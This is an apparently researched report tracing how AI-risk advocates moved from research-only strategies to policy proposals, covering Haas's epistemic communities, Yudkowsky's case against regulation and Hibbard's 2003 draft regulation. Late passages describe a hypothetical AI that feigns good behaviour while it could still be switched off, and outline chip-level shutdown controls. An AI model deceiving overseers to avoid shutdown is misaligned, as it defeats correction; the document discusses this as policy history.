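# How AI risk advocates came to make demands of governments: from research only to the first policy proposals

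## What an epistemic community is, and what counts as a policy enterprise

From about 2000, a small number of researchers and writers warned that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans could end in catastrophe. For some fifteen years most of them argued for research and asked governments for nothing, though such a warning would seem to call for laws, treaties or at least public money. In the second half of the 2010s they began to study AI governance, draw up general principles and make specific requests of states. The term "AI risk community" covers the people and organisations whose main concern, from about 2000, was catastrophe from AI that surpasses human ability.

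The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) began work in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which did much of the early research on AI governance, operated at Oxford from 2005 to 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started in 2014 and organised the 2017 Asilomar conference.

To say when AI risk advocates acquired a policy agenda, one has to know what kind of group they were and what would count as an agenda. Political scientists who study how experts influence states have a concept for this, the epistemic community, which by definition has a shared policy enterprise.

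### Haas's definition

The standard account is that of Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community, on this account, is a network of professionals who have recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. They may come from several disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They have in common:

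- values, or "normative and principled beliefs", which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which they can work out what a given policy would achieve;
- notions of validity, meaning criteria internal to the group for weighing and testing knowledge;
- a policy enterprise, which is "a set of common practices associated with a set of problems" to which they direct their professional skill, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

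Haas's case study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), gives a clear example of each. It covers the atmospheric scientists and officials who pressed for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases then common in spray cans and plastic foam, because these gases were depleting the ozone layer. The group's values are clearest in its disputes with opponents. In a 1988 interview, a scientist at a non-governmental organisation described the other side as "Martians" with "a different standard of values".

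The causal belief dates from 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in the stratosphere. This belief did not follow from the data alone. James Lovelock had found CFCs in the stratosphere using new detection equipment he had designed, but he thought they were inert and harmless.

To judge whether claims were valid, the experts all relied on computer models of the stratosphere. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes occur there, and most models included about 150 or fewer of them. The modellers projected ozone concentrations a hundred years ahead, and the results were very sensitive to the inputs. The projected effects on public health were 90 percent greater if CFC emissions grew at 2.5 percent a year than if they grew at 1.2 percent. People who accept such models can disagree about a growth rate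 and still agree on what would resolve the disagreement.

The policy enterprise was the regulation of CFCs. Members of the network gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them develop national, international and industry policy. In October 1987 the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told a Senate hearing that he saw a need for "immediate additional cuts" in emissions of the gases responsible. Some members held government office. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a teaching chart of the members Haas identified, lists two State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, alongside Rowland, Molina and the meteorologist Paul Crutzen.

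### Uncertainty, interpretation, institutions

Haas calls the causal logic simple. Governments face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate, or one in which their success depends heavily on what other states choose to do. They need an account of how some physical or social process works and how various actions would affect it, which only specialists can give. Raw figures and guesses about rivals' intentions are not much help. Officials do not always notice this need, and it often takes a crisis or shock to break their habits. A scientific finding that reaches the news can be such a shock.

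The experts then interpret the problem in light of their own values and causal beliefs. By explaining causes and effects, they may lead a government to discover a new interest, and they narrow its choices by ruling out options as unworkable. Haas recognises that a minister may consult experts to justify a policy already chosen, or to have someone to share the blame if it fails. Even then, he argues, the experts sometimes move policy towards goals that politicians never had in mind.

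An epistemic community's influence lasts when its members take up posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, and their view of the problem becomes the way the office works. Cooperation that starts like this can outlast the balance of power that made it possible. According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the decisive step in the ozone case was the community's influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because this changed the conditions under which every other government and firm had to decide.

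Haas is concerned with the political influence of experts and leaves aside whether their advice is correct. The knowledge an epistemic community provides is what its members agree on, which is not necessarily true. One can therefore ask whether the people who warned about AI formed such a community without first deciding whether they were right. Haas also concedes that power limits this influence. In John Ikenberry's study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, from the same special issue, experts could agree only in areas removed from day-to-day politics.

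An epistemic community can form before any state calls for it. Dunlop's handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities* (2011), which reviews two decades of work on the concept, distinguishes communities that formed on their own in the research world, and entered politics once decision-makers wanted advice, from panels that decision-makers picked for their own purposes. Haas originally had the first kind in mind. Experts in such a community may share a good deal for a long time while no government is listening.

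### Interest groups, disciplines and movements

Many groups besides epistemic communities try to shape policy, and Haas distinguishes them by what their members share. The table combines the two grids he uses to do this.

| Group | Values | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | shared | shared | consensual | shared |
| Interest groups and social movements | shared | not shared | disputed or absent | shared |
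| Disciplines and professions | not shared | shared | consensual | not shared |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | not shared | not shared | disputed or absent | shared |
| Legislators and bureaucratic agencies | not shared | not shared | disputed or absent | not shared |

An interest group or a social movement may want the same thing as a group of experts, and want it just as much. But Haas holds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the management of whaling, he distinguishes the cetologists, who formed the epistemic community, from industry managers, who had an economic interest to defend, and environmentalists, who lobbied for a cause.

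A discipline is not an epistemic community, because its members don't share the same values. Economists as a whole share methods and a body of knowledge, but not a view of what ought to happen. Keynesians, a subgroup of economists, can form an epistemic community because they "systematically contribute to a concrete set of projects" that reflect their preferred ideas. Such a subgroup draws its ethical standards from its approach to the issue, whereas a profession draws them from a professional code. Government offices also differ from epistemic communities, because they work largely to preserve their missions and budgets.

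In practice, the line between experts and lobbyists is less clear than in the table. According to Dunlop, James Sebenius objected in the 1992 special issue that experts who want results must bargain and find allies to turn a "natural coalition" of people who already believe them into a winning one. An epistemic community that does this well will look much like a campaign from outside. The withdrawal test is also hard to apply, because it depends on what people would do if the evidence went against them, and for many communities that never happens.

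### Two readings of "policy enterprise"

Haas is less consistent about the policy enterprise than about the other three features. In his formal definition, he describes it as "common practices". When he compares epistemic communities with related groups, he glosses the term as "common interests" and treats it as part of what sets epistemic communities apart. A little later he writes that members are reluctant to deal with "policy agendas outside their common policy enterprise", which makes the enterprise itself sound like an agenda. Then, in his closing remarks on method, he allows that members of any knowledge-based group, including a discipline or a profession, "may share criteria of validity and a policy enterprise". There he distinguishes epistemic communities from these groups by their shared values and causal beliefs, not by their policy enterprise. According to a footnote, the contributors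 had discussed the phrase "policy project", but Haas left it out of the formal definition.

These passages support two readings of "policy enterprise". On the weak reading, any common professional practice directed at a problem counts. Researchers who attend the same workshops, work on the same danger and hope their work will benefit humanity have a policy enterprise, even if none of them has ever thought about legislation. On the strong reading, they have one only if they share a set of policy proposals. The example of the ozone community doesn't settle which reading is correct, because its members did common research and also pressed for regulation.

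Later scholars mostly lean towards the strong reading, usually without arguing for it. Dunlop sorts the four features into means and ends. Values, causal beliefs and standards of validity are the substantive knowledge a community can offer, while the policy enterprise is "the most overtly political component" and consists of the community's end objectives. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, restates the definition as experts who persuade others of their shared causal beliefs and policy goals.

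Cross also gives, in passing, what is probably the best argument for the strong reading. She argues against a proposal to treat epistemic communities as one kind of "community of practice", a group whose members do the same sort of thing in the same sort of setting. She replies that the members of such a group may not know that they share a practice, and may have no shared motive, let alone specific policy goals. If a common practice were enough for a policy enterprise, having a policy enterprise would add little to what a community of practice already has, and Haas would have had little reason to include the word "policy".

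The weak reading, however, is closer to the wording of the formal definition. It also fits expert groups that do not choose their own ends. Dunlop cites Amy Verdun's study of the Delors Committee, whose experts worked out how to achieve a European monetary union that political leaders already wanted. And on Dunlop's account of Haas, a community loses its authority to advise without its causal beliefs and standards of validity, which makes these the indispensable features. A group that has both but makes no proposals might therefore still be an epistemic community, even though it has not yet said what it wants.

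Few people have had to resolve this ambiguity. Dunlop counted 638 articles, chapters and books that cite Haas's article and found that scholars rarely identify a community by checking all four features. More often they use the term as a metaphor for any experts who advise on policy. The choice matters a great deal here, because a group that does joint research on a danger but refuses on principle to lobby would satisfy the weak reading from the start and not the strong one. This report uses the strong reading and notes where the weak one would change the answer.

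### From a stance to a shared ask

The strong reading still leaves a wide gap between silence about government and a common set of proposals. A group can fill that gap by degrees, and it helps to have separate names for them:

- A stance on policy is a view on whether the group should seek government action at all. The view that it should not is also a stance.
- The study of policy, or governance research, is inquiry into how institutions could manage advanced AI. Those who do it need not recommend anything to anyone.
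- A principle is a general statement of how people should develop or use AI, with no named enforcer.
- An ask is a request in which the author names a public body, states an act, and is specific enough for others to tell later whether the body has done it.
- An ask held in common is one that people in different parts of the community put forward or endorse.

On the strong reading, asks amount to a policy enterprise only when the community's members share them. The steps and the three-part test for an ask are this reference's own, and Haas and the scholars who followed him do not use them. Communities do not have to go through the steps in sequence. A writer may make an ask without having studied policy, and a community may stay at one step for a decade or skip it.

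An invented example shows what the test excludes. "Developers should examine powerful systems for dangers before release" is a principle. "Governments should make sure that developers examine powerful systems" is closer to an ask, but it names no government, and almost any official could claim to have complied. "By the end of next year, the British Parliament should require developers to submit the results of these examinations to a regulator" is an ask, even if it is a poor idea or Parliament ignores it, because anyone could check in two years whether Parliament had complied.

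The test is strict and would exclude some of the ozone scientists' public statements. McElroy called for immediate additional cuts, but in the words that *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* reports, he did not specify an amount, a date or the authority that should impose them. Diplomats had to be more exact. The American position for the 1987 treaty negotiations defined a country's consumption of CFCs as its production, minus exports, plus imports, minus the amounts destroyed. A formula like that makes it possible to check whether a country has made a cut of the size demanded.

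How widely members must share a request before it counts as common is a matter of judgement, but requiring unanimity would be too strict. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control. They are a textbook case of an epistemic community, yet Adler found several factions among them, with some common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. A request from a single author or organisation becomes evidence about the community only when others with different employers and research interests take it up.

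## The research-only strategy and its case against regulation, 2001 to 2013

One year after SIAI began work, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should do close to nothing about dangerous AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is mainly about how to design what he called a Friendly AI, a system that makes its own plans, may improve itself far beyond the human level, and still acts for people's benefit. In "Policy Implications", the last chapter before the appendix, Yudkowsky considers three things a society might do about AI and marks each with a plus or a minus in its heading. He gives a minus to regulation and to relinquishment, which means giving up the technology altogether, and a plus to "selective support".

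### Two minuses and a plus

Before judging any policy, Yudkowsky asked his readers to compare risks instead of trying to avoid all risk. He regarded AI as an existential risk, one that could wipe out humanity or permanently curtail its future, and he thought people facing such a risk will favor any plan that promises to avoid it entirely. In his example, one plan has a 95 percent chance of exposing the world to a 90 percent risk and a supposed 5 percent chance of avoiding all risk. The alternative is a definite 20 percent risk. The first plan has about an 86 percent chance of disaster (0.95 × 0.90), yet it can look more attractive because it offers some hope of complete safety.

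Yudkowsky had two further reasons to oppose delay. First, he also feared molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. He thought safe AI would do more to reduce that danger than safe nanotechnology would do to reduce the danger from AI, so AI should come first. Second, he expected cheaper computing to make it easier to build an AI of some kind, but not to make it friendly, which depends on understanding rather than processing speed. The longer the world waited, the less skill it would take to build an AI, until "any good hacker" might manage it.

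His first objection to regulation was that he expected the people writing the rules to misunderstand AI. Every compulsory design feature he had heard proposed was one that nobody could remove or override, like the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He blamed this on a habit of imagining an AI as a human-like captive that wants to rebel, and he expected Congress or a committee of eminent scientists to imagine it the same way. He conceded that a review board could do some good without being wiser than the best researchers. But it would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it would impose its ideas on all the other projects too. He also argued that official backing for any one theory, including his own, would bring political influence into a field that needed free argument.

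Even a correct theory would be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a design has a listed feature, but can hardly check whether the programmers have been honest with themselves about their reasons. Yudkowsky compared this to a law that orders programmers to write modular code (code in cleanly separated parts). Someone who does not understand the idea will write code that looks modular but probably isn't. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could objectively enforce and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI. He much preferred informal pressure from people free to judge for themselves how well a project was doing. He also objected on ethical grounds that having a bright idea does not entitle a person to power over others, and that claiming power this way stops working as soon as someone else makes the same claim.

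The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed relinquishment in a 2000 magazine article, writing that "we" must give up such technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" exists. He argued that opponents of AI fail if anyone builds it even once, whereas opponents of cloning can succeed by keeping it rare. If the United States and most other countries banned AI, computing power would still grow, putting AI within reach of states outside the ban, then smaller groups, and eventually a lone programmer in a basement. Anyone who thought the world could abandon computing should first, he suggested, get it to abandon nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He also argued that a failed ban would do harm by driving AI projects out of public view, stopping safety ideas from spreading among academics, and giving the lead to people less likely to care about safety.

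Selective support means speeding up the technology one prefers. For Yudkowsky, its chief merit was that each extra researcher or donor brings Friendly AI a little closer, whereas a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has gathered enough political power. SIAI was already working this way, through its own Friendly AI project and its efforts to win over other developers. Yudkowsky recommended that anyone else who wanted to affect the outcome do the same, either independently or by supporting SIAI.

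### Everyone, a majority or a few

Yudkowsky gave these verdicts a common basis in 2008, when his chapter *Artificial Intelligence in global risk*, in the collection *Global catastrophic risks*, classified strategies by how many people have to go along with them. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the member countries of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to accomplish a specific task. Halting a technology tends to require unanimity, slowing it requires a majority, and speeding up a preferred alternative needs only local effort. The three policies of 2001 fit this scheme quite well, with relinquishment as the unanimous strategy, regulation as the majoritarian one and selective support as the local one.

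Which kind of strategy can work depends, he argued, on facts about AI that nobody gets to choose:

| What a single AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do | What safety requires |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | A majority of them can protect humanity from a few hostile AIs | Most developers build safely |
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | Even one, with the help of human institutions, can hold off any number of hostile AIs | One project succeeds at some point |
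| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity | The first past that threshold can stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | One project succeeds before anyone else builds a less careful AI |
| One AI can destroy humanity in spite of Friendly AIs | None can stop people from building one AI after another | Nobody ever makes the mistake, which is hopeless |

Legislation has a place in this scheme where safety depends on most developers rather than all of them. Yudkowsky suggested that a law might require researchers to report their safety strategies publicly, or penalise those whose AIs cause damage. Such a law would not prevent every mistake, but in that situation it would not need to. This was much milder than his 2001 verdict, although he offered it as an illustration and did not address it to any government.

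He did not expect to live in that situation. He thought AI would probably improve in sharp jumps, so that the outcome would depend on the first system past the threshold. One of his reasons was an analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement an AI makes to itself triggers an average of 1.0006 more, the process can grow without limit, but at 0.9994 it stops after about 1,700 improvements on average. A tiny difference in ability could therefore determine whether a system stalls or keeps improving.

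He also had an argument that did not depend on being right about the jumps. An AI that stays friendly under extreme conditions should stay friendly under mild ones, but plans made for slow-growing AI would fail catastrophically if AI grew fast. He therefore thought it safer to prepare for a jump and switch to a majoritarian strategy if none came. The local route also looked easier to him because a hundred million dollars, though hard to raise, is far easier to come by than global political change.

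### The premises

Yudkowsky never set out the case against seeking regulation as a single argument. Taken together, his writings of 2001 and 2008 rest it on four premises:

- Laws on AI safety would be unworkable, because legislators could neither choose good rules nor tell whether developers were keeping them.
- The leading projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI, so their free choices would be safer than a committee's.
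- A hard takeoff, meaning a very fast rise of AI from about human level to far beyond it, would leave no time for law.
- Political movements are slow and usually fail, so effort is better spent on research.

### Lawmakers and leading researchers

In 2003 Yudkowsky, who had doubts about legislation, challenged advocates of regulation to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to be enforceable, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no one who had argued with him for regulation had ever met the challenge. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, quoted it in full in a message of 29 May 2003. Hibbard had complained in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that SIAI ignored the political process, and he later drafted a regulation of his own. The challenge comes close to the test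 for an ask, and it was a fair demand to make of people who called for "regulation" without specifying any.

Critics had charged that officials could not understand the designs. Hibbard's reply, *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), put the burden on the designers, who would have to satisfy regulators that a system was safe, as makers of other dangerous technologies do. Later legislation has mostly taken this form. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A California law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which is very nearly the measure Yudkowsky had imagined in 2008. Neither law contains anything like Asimov's laws, so Yudkowsky has so far been wrong about the kind of rule legislators would choose.

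His doubts about enforcement have held up better. A developer can publish a plan, pass the tests and still build something dangerous, and a court might have no way to tell. But it was odd for Yudkowsky to require a guarantee, since he had opened the same chapter by criticising people who reject a smaller risk in the hope of having none. By his own reasoning, a law should be judged by whether it makes disaster less likely.

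People who knew how companies work attacked the trust in leading researchers. In *My true rejection*, a post from about 2011 on the discussion forum LessWrong, a critic explained why he would not give SIAI money. He argued that even well-meaning researchers could work inside a corporation that made them behave selfishly. He had once worked for a firm whose poor medical software raised child mortality, according to an epidemiological study, and whose programmers scoffed at the idea that they were doing harm. One defender of SIAI replied that nobody who understood the theory of Friendly AI would leave it out, since that would be suicide. This is true of people who understand and accept the theory, but it gives no reason to expect them to be in the lead.

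By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer seemed to expect the market to select for careful projects. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he said that a safe project would need a level of concern "way, way beyond" anything then visible in AI projects. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, added that the fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of existing methods, unlike a system built for safety from the start. If so, careful projects would tend to be slower, and the market would not select for them.

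Later events only partly support Yudkowsky's premise that those who aimed highest would be among the most aware of the danger. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. But these companies built their systems largely by applying enormous computing power to fairly general learning methods. Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that abundant computing would erode the advantage of the cleverest designers and make friendliness a heavier burden, so by his own account the premise was weakest in conditions like these. He thought humanity might come through with ten first-rank projects competing under such conditions, "but not a hundred".

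### Hard takeoff and the time for law

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it came out, thought the quarrel over regulation was really about how fast AI would take off. He described two camps in a message of 23 May 2003, which Hibbard quoted in his reply. One camp thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, in which a radical insight into AI design would lead one particular system to improve itself rapidly. The other expected a soft takeoff, in which people would approach true AI gradually, so government regulation and careful peer review might be of some use. Goertzel thought much of what SIAI said applied to a hard takeoff, while Hibbard was exploring the possibilities of a soft one. He himself expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

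Hibbard agreed that regulation would come too late if machines surpassed people before the public had time to react, but he expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and that point. Goertzel later moved further away from SIAI. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he set out the institute's argument, including its claim that an AI without provable safeguards would probably lead to a hard takeoff. He wrote that the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them.

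Only part of the case against regulation depended on speed. Yudkowsky's 2001 points about committees, verification and political influence would apply just as well if AI took fifty years to arrive. On 29 May 2003 he wrote to the same mailing list that Congress could not understand how little it knew, and that democracy gave people an "illusion of infallibility". Someone who believed this would distrust a law on AI even if the legislature had decades to prepare it.

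A hard takeoff also doesn't rule out laws passed in advance. It leaves no time to pass a law after it begins, but a legislature could act ten years earlier, and having no second chance would make early action more urgent. Yudkowsky's scheme of 2008 further assumes that a single project outside the law can destroy everyone, so binding most developers is not enough. Even then, binding most of the leading developers would improve the odds that the first one to succeed was a safe one. The law could still make things worse by holding back careful developers and letting careless ones pass them, as he had argued in 2001, but that is an objection to a badly enforced law, and it applies at any speed of takeoff.

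AI has since improved over many years and largely in public, and parliaments have had time to hold hearings and pass laws. This is closer to what Hibbard expected than to a sudden breakthrough in a single laboratory. He could still be wrong about takeoff, because that dispute is about what happens once AI reaches roughly human level. Progress could accelerate sharply at that point if AI systems do most of the work of AI research.

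### Slow movements and late starts

Nobody in these debates denied that political movements are slow. In 2008 Yudkowsky advised people not to bother with one unless they would devote their whole lives to it, and added that one life would not be enough. He also warned that history books focus on the few movements that made a difference and leave out the many that came to nothing. The campaign to protect the ozone layer is the kind of success that gets remembered, and it took thirteen years to get from a scientific hypothesis to a treaty.

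The critic on LessWrong drew the opposite conclusion from the same slowness. He asked why SIAI did not lobby politicians to regulate or hold back dangerous projects, and why it did not start trying to shift public debate at once. One reply in *My true rejection* gave several practical reasons. Explaining enough for politicians to tell a plausible Friendly AI project from a hopeless one would be "basically impossible". If powerful people began to take AI seriously, they might start more projects of their own. SIAI was also small and had almost no political connections. These are good reasons for a small institute not to expect quick results, but weaker reasons for nobody to start, since a group gains political connections mainly by doing political work.

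Yudkowsky's fallback plan has the same weakness. He proposed to prepare for a hard takeoff and switch to a majoritarian strategy if the takeoff did not happen. But he had also said that a majoritarian strategy takes decades. A community that waits to see how fast AI develops before it starts to build a movement will start very late, and its technical work, however useful, will have won it no votes and no allies in government. The comparison with the bridge holds for engineering, where a stronger design also covers the easier case, but technical preparation for a hard takeoff does not build the majority that a majoritarian strategy needs.

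The local strategy was not cheap either. Yudkowsky had weighed political change against raising a hundred million dollars, and five years later his institute was nowhere near that scale. MIRI (2013) said it was "somewhat funding limited" in hiring researchers and that a small workshop cost only about $5,000.

### The narrowing to mathematics

Before 2013 SIAI did much besides technical research. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summed up its work as "research, education, and conferences". In February 2011, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, while Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications. SIAI's *Strategic Plan* that year aimed to advance research and cultivate "a broad community". SIAI aimed these activities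 at academics, programmers and donors, and none of them at governments.

According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute provisionally decided in mid-2012 to cut back its outreach, when Singularity University, an educational organisation, offered to take over MIRI's annual conference. The deal closed that December. Between January and March 2013, MIRI's staff spent dozens of hours on planning and consulted more than twenty outside advisers. In April, MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI.

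MIRI's reasons had little to do with the argument of 2001. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and FHI at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge could do it with more prestige. Strategic research, the study of how technologies will develop and which interventions look most promising, was valuable when done well, but few people could do it. It was also speculative and depended on assumptions that many academics did not share. But a clearly stated mathematical problem can interest a mathematician who cares nothing about AI risk. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on it within hours.

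MIRI's standard example of such a problem was the "Löbian obstacle", named after the logician Martin Löb. His theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that reasons within such a system will therefore have trouble proving that it can trust a successor that reasons in the same way, which is a problem if the AI is meant to improve itself many times and remain safe. The first workshop on such problems, in November 2012, had four participants, and the second, in April 2013, had twelve. Strategic research continued, and Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, but it received only a minority of the research budget.

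Yudkowsky explained the approach more bluntly in October 2013, in the conversation that Open Philanthropy published. He said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem by itself and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". Muehlhauser favoured the approach because he thought that some strategic insights would come only from trying to build safe systems, and that technical problems attracted abler people, who could then think about strategy too.

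One of their visitors, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, doubted that developers had to build safety in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development it can be added, while designing for safety from the beginning requires less technical work but much more outreach. MIRI had chosen to build from the ground up, yet it cut its outreach in the same year. It could answer that others were better placed to persuade people, and that it wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) went further and left most outreach and strategic research to FHI, CSER, FLI and others.

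### Is opposition to regulation a policy position?

Hibbard thought that opposing regulation was itself a policy position. He saw three broad public policy choices for AI: to prohibit it, to allow it without regulation, or to allow it and regulate it. In his reply of May 2003, he attributed the second choice to SIAI and to most members of SL4, the mailing list where the argument took place. In one sense he was plainly right. A person who argues that Congress should leave an industry alone has a view about what Congress should do, and business lobbies spend a lot of money promoting such views. Had Yudkowsky urged Congress to vote down a particular bill, he would have been making a demand of government.

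The policy chapter of 2001 makes no proposals to governments. Yudkowsky opposed no particular bill, and he addressed his recommendations to people who might do or fund research. His opposition to regulation was still a stance on policy, and others may well have shared it, if Hibbard, who favored regulation, judged the mailing list correctly. But they had no proposals in common, so they had what Haas calls a policy enterprise only on a weak reading of the term, in which a shared stance is enough.

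The stance on regulation also changed. In 2001 SIAI's leading thinker held that regulation would do harm. MIRI's strategy for 2013 contains no argument against regulation and does not mention governments. An organisation that thinks a law would be harmful and one that leaves lobbying to others will both stay away from the legislature, but only the first has a reason to object when others campaign for the law. By 2013 MIRI's published reasons for concentrating on mathematics were largely about staff, money and prestige. These could change without MIRI giving up a principle, and in 2024 it took up policy work itself.

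## Early calls for regulation that did not become a shared agenda

Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI before he quarreled with SIAI. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics magazine, Hibbard (2001) predicted that the public would approve of rules requiring intelligent machines to love all humans, as it does of safety rules for cars and household chemicals. He agreed with Joy that a ban was unlikely, because voters would not give up the prospect of wealth without work. He did not say in the column who would enforce the rules, and he was in no hurry, since he expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years. Two years later, Yudkowsky pressed him for details.

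### The exchange of May 2003

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard posted his critique of SIAI's guidelines to two mailing lists, SL4 and AGI. He argued first that the most dangerous AIs would get their values from the organisations that paid for them. A corporation would want profit, and a government would want political and military power. Well-meaning researchers could not prevent this, because rich organisations would hire them, buy their ideas, read their papers or, if they were governments, seize the work. He was worried about machines that would cost $5 billion, not ones on a researcher's desk. He thought only a strong public movement could force the owners of these machines to protect everyone's interests, and that the movement would need to secure a law and an agency to monitor AI development.

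Yudkowsky answered within a day, in a message that Hibbard keeps on his website. He thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong danger, because few people want to destroy the world and someone was more likely to do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it fair ones, and that anyone else would lose control of it, so a fight over its values was a fight over "who gets to commit suicide". He rejected six assumptions that he saw behind Hibbard's politics, including that everybody's AI would improve at roughly the same rate and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them.

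Hibbard disowned several of the six, but he defended inspection. He pointed out that government workers already judged the safety of nuclear reactors, which nobody thought was simple either. Other subscribers had less patience with the public he wanted to mobilise. Samantha Atkins, in a message Hibbard also kept, complained that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map.

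On 26 May Hibbard answered the objections one at a time. Some subscribers feared that rules would slow down honest projects and let outlaws win. He replied that having to hide their computers and staff would slow outlaws down too, while a federal project might have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. But he wrote in the same message that regulation would be counter-productive for the time being, because nobody was near real machine intelligence. Yudkowsky issued his challenge that same day to name one enforceable regulation, and Hibbard met it three days later.

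### The draft regulation

Hibbard began by admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, law or security and that professionals would have to refine his ideas. His one-sentence regulation would apply to every machine that learns and whose speed reaches a threshold of N mathematical operations per second. By learning he meant that the machine's responses to inputs change over time. Such a machine would have to start out with human happiness as its only reward, or "reinforcement value". Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its output would serve as the reward.

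He guessed that N might be 10^15, a thousand trillion. He wanted a figure high enough to leave ordinary computing alone and low enough to exclude intelligence much greater than a person's. Most weather models do not learn, so they would be exempt at any speed. Owners of harmless learning programs above the limit could apply for an exemption and accept an inspection, and courts would settle disputes.

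Hibbard then described two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the threshold. It could include private contractors and several competing designs, and its funding would draw talented people away from illegal projects. In the looser version, the government would also license outside projects and place inspectors on their design teams, similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept in September 2026. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. In both versions, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design.

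To catch violators he looked mainly to hardware, observing that chip factories are far less common than chips. He proposed that every chip faster than N/M, where M is 1,000 or 10,000, contain a control. With N at 10^15, the threshold would be 10^12 or 10^11 operations per second. The control would detect when the chip was working in a large cluster on one tightly connected problem, and would shut it down unless it held an inspection certificate. The government could also ban open sales of such chips and reserve them for inspected server centres. The police would recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many people and some of them will take bribes or fall out with each other.

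Hibbard borrowed the chip control from TCPA, an industry scheme for building copyright protection into computers. Earlier that year, he had warned in *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?* (Hibbard, 2003) that TCPA would strengthen software monopolies and give institutions far more control over individuals. He mentioned his opposition to TCPA in the draft but did not explain why the same mechanism would be safer if a government controlled it.

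For other countries, he proposed treaties like those on certain weapons. They would prohibit military use of learning machines above the threshold and set up bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to coordinate regulation. He thought all this would be temporary, because safe superintelligent AIs would eventually take over the job.

### The objection to the happiness rule

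Yudkowsky replied on the same day as the draft, and Hibbard quoted him at some length. Under the rule, an AI gets its reward whenever the recogniser registers happiness. It could achieve that by making people's lives better, but also by giving everyone a euphoric drug or filling the world with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that have the right expressions. The AI will go on pleasing people while it is too weak to replace them with mannequins, or calculates that it would lose the resulting fight, so its behaviour will look correct for as long as anyone could still switch it off.

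This is a serious problem for the rest of the draft, because the inspectors would check whether each machine had the required reward. They would pass a machine with a fatal flaw, and the law would have put the same flaw into every large machine in the country. Hibbard had written the kind of misconceived design requirement that Yudkowsky in 2001 had expected from legislators.

Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was describing a stupid machine. He said a truly intelligent one would build a model of the world and learn from it that human happiness is associated with family, food, freedom and meaningful work. He compared it to a baby, whose simple pleasure in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would rule out any values defined by something a machine can observe. He thought SIAI's own guidelines escaped this objection only because they left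 their main terms undefined, which would let a dishonest developer interpret them in any way.

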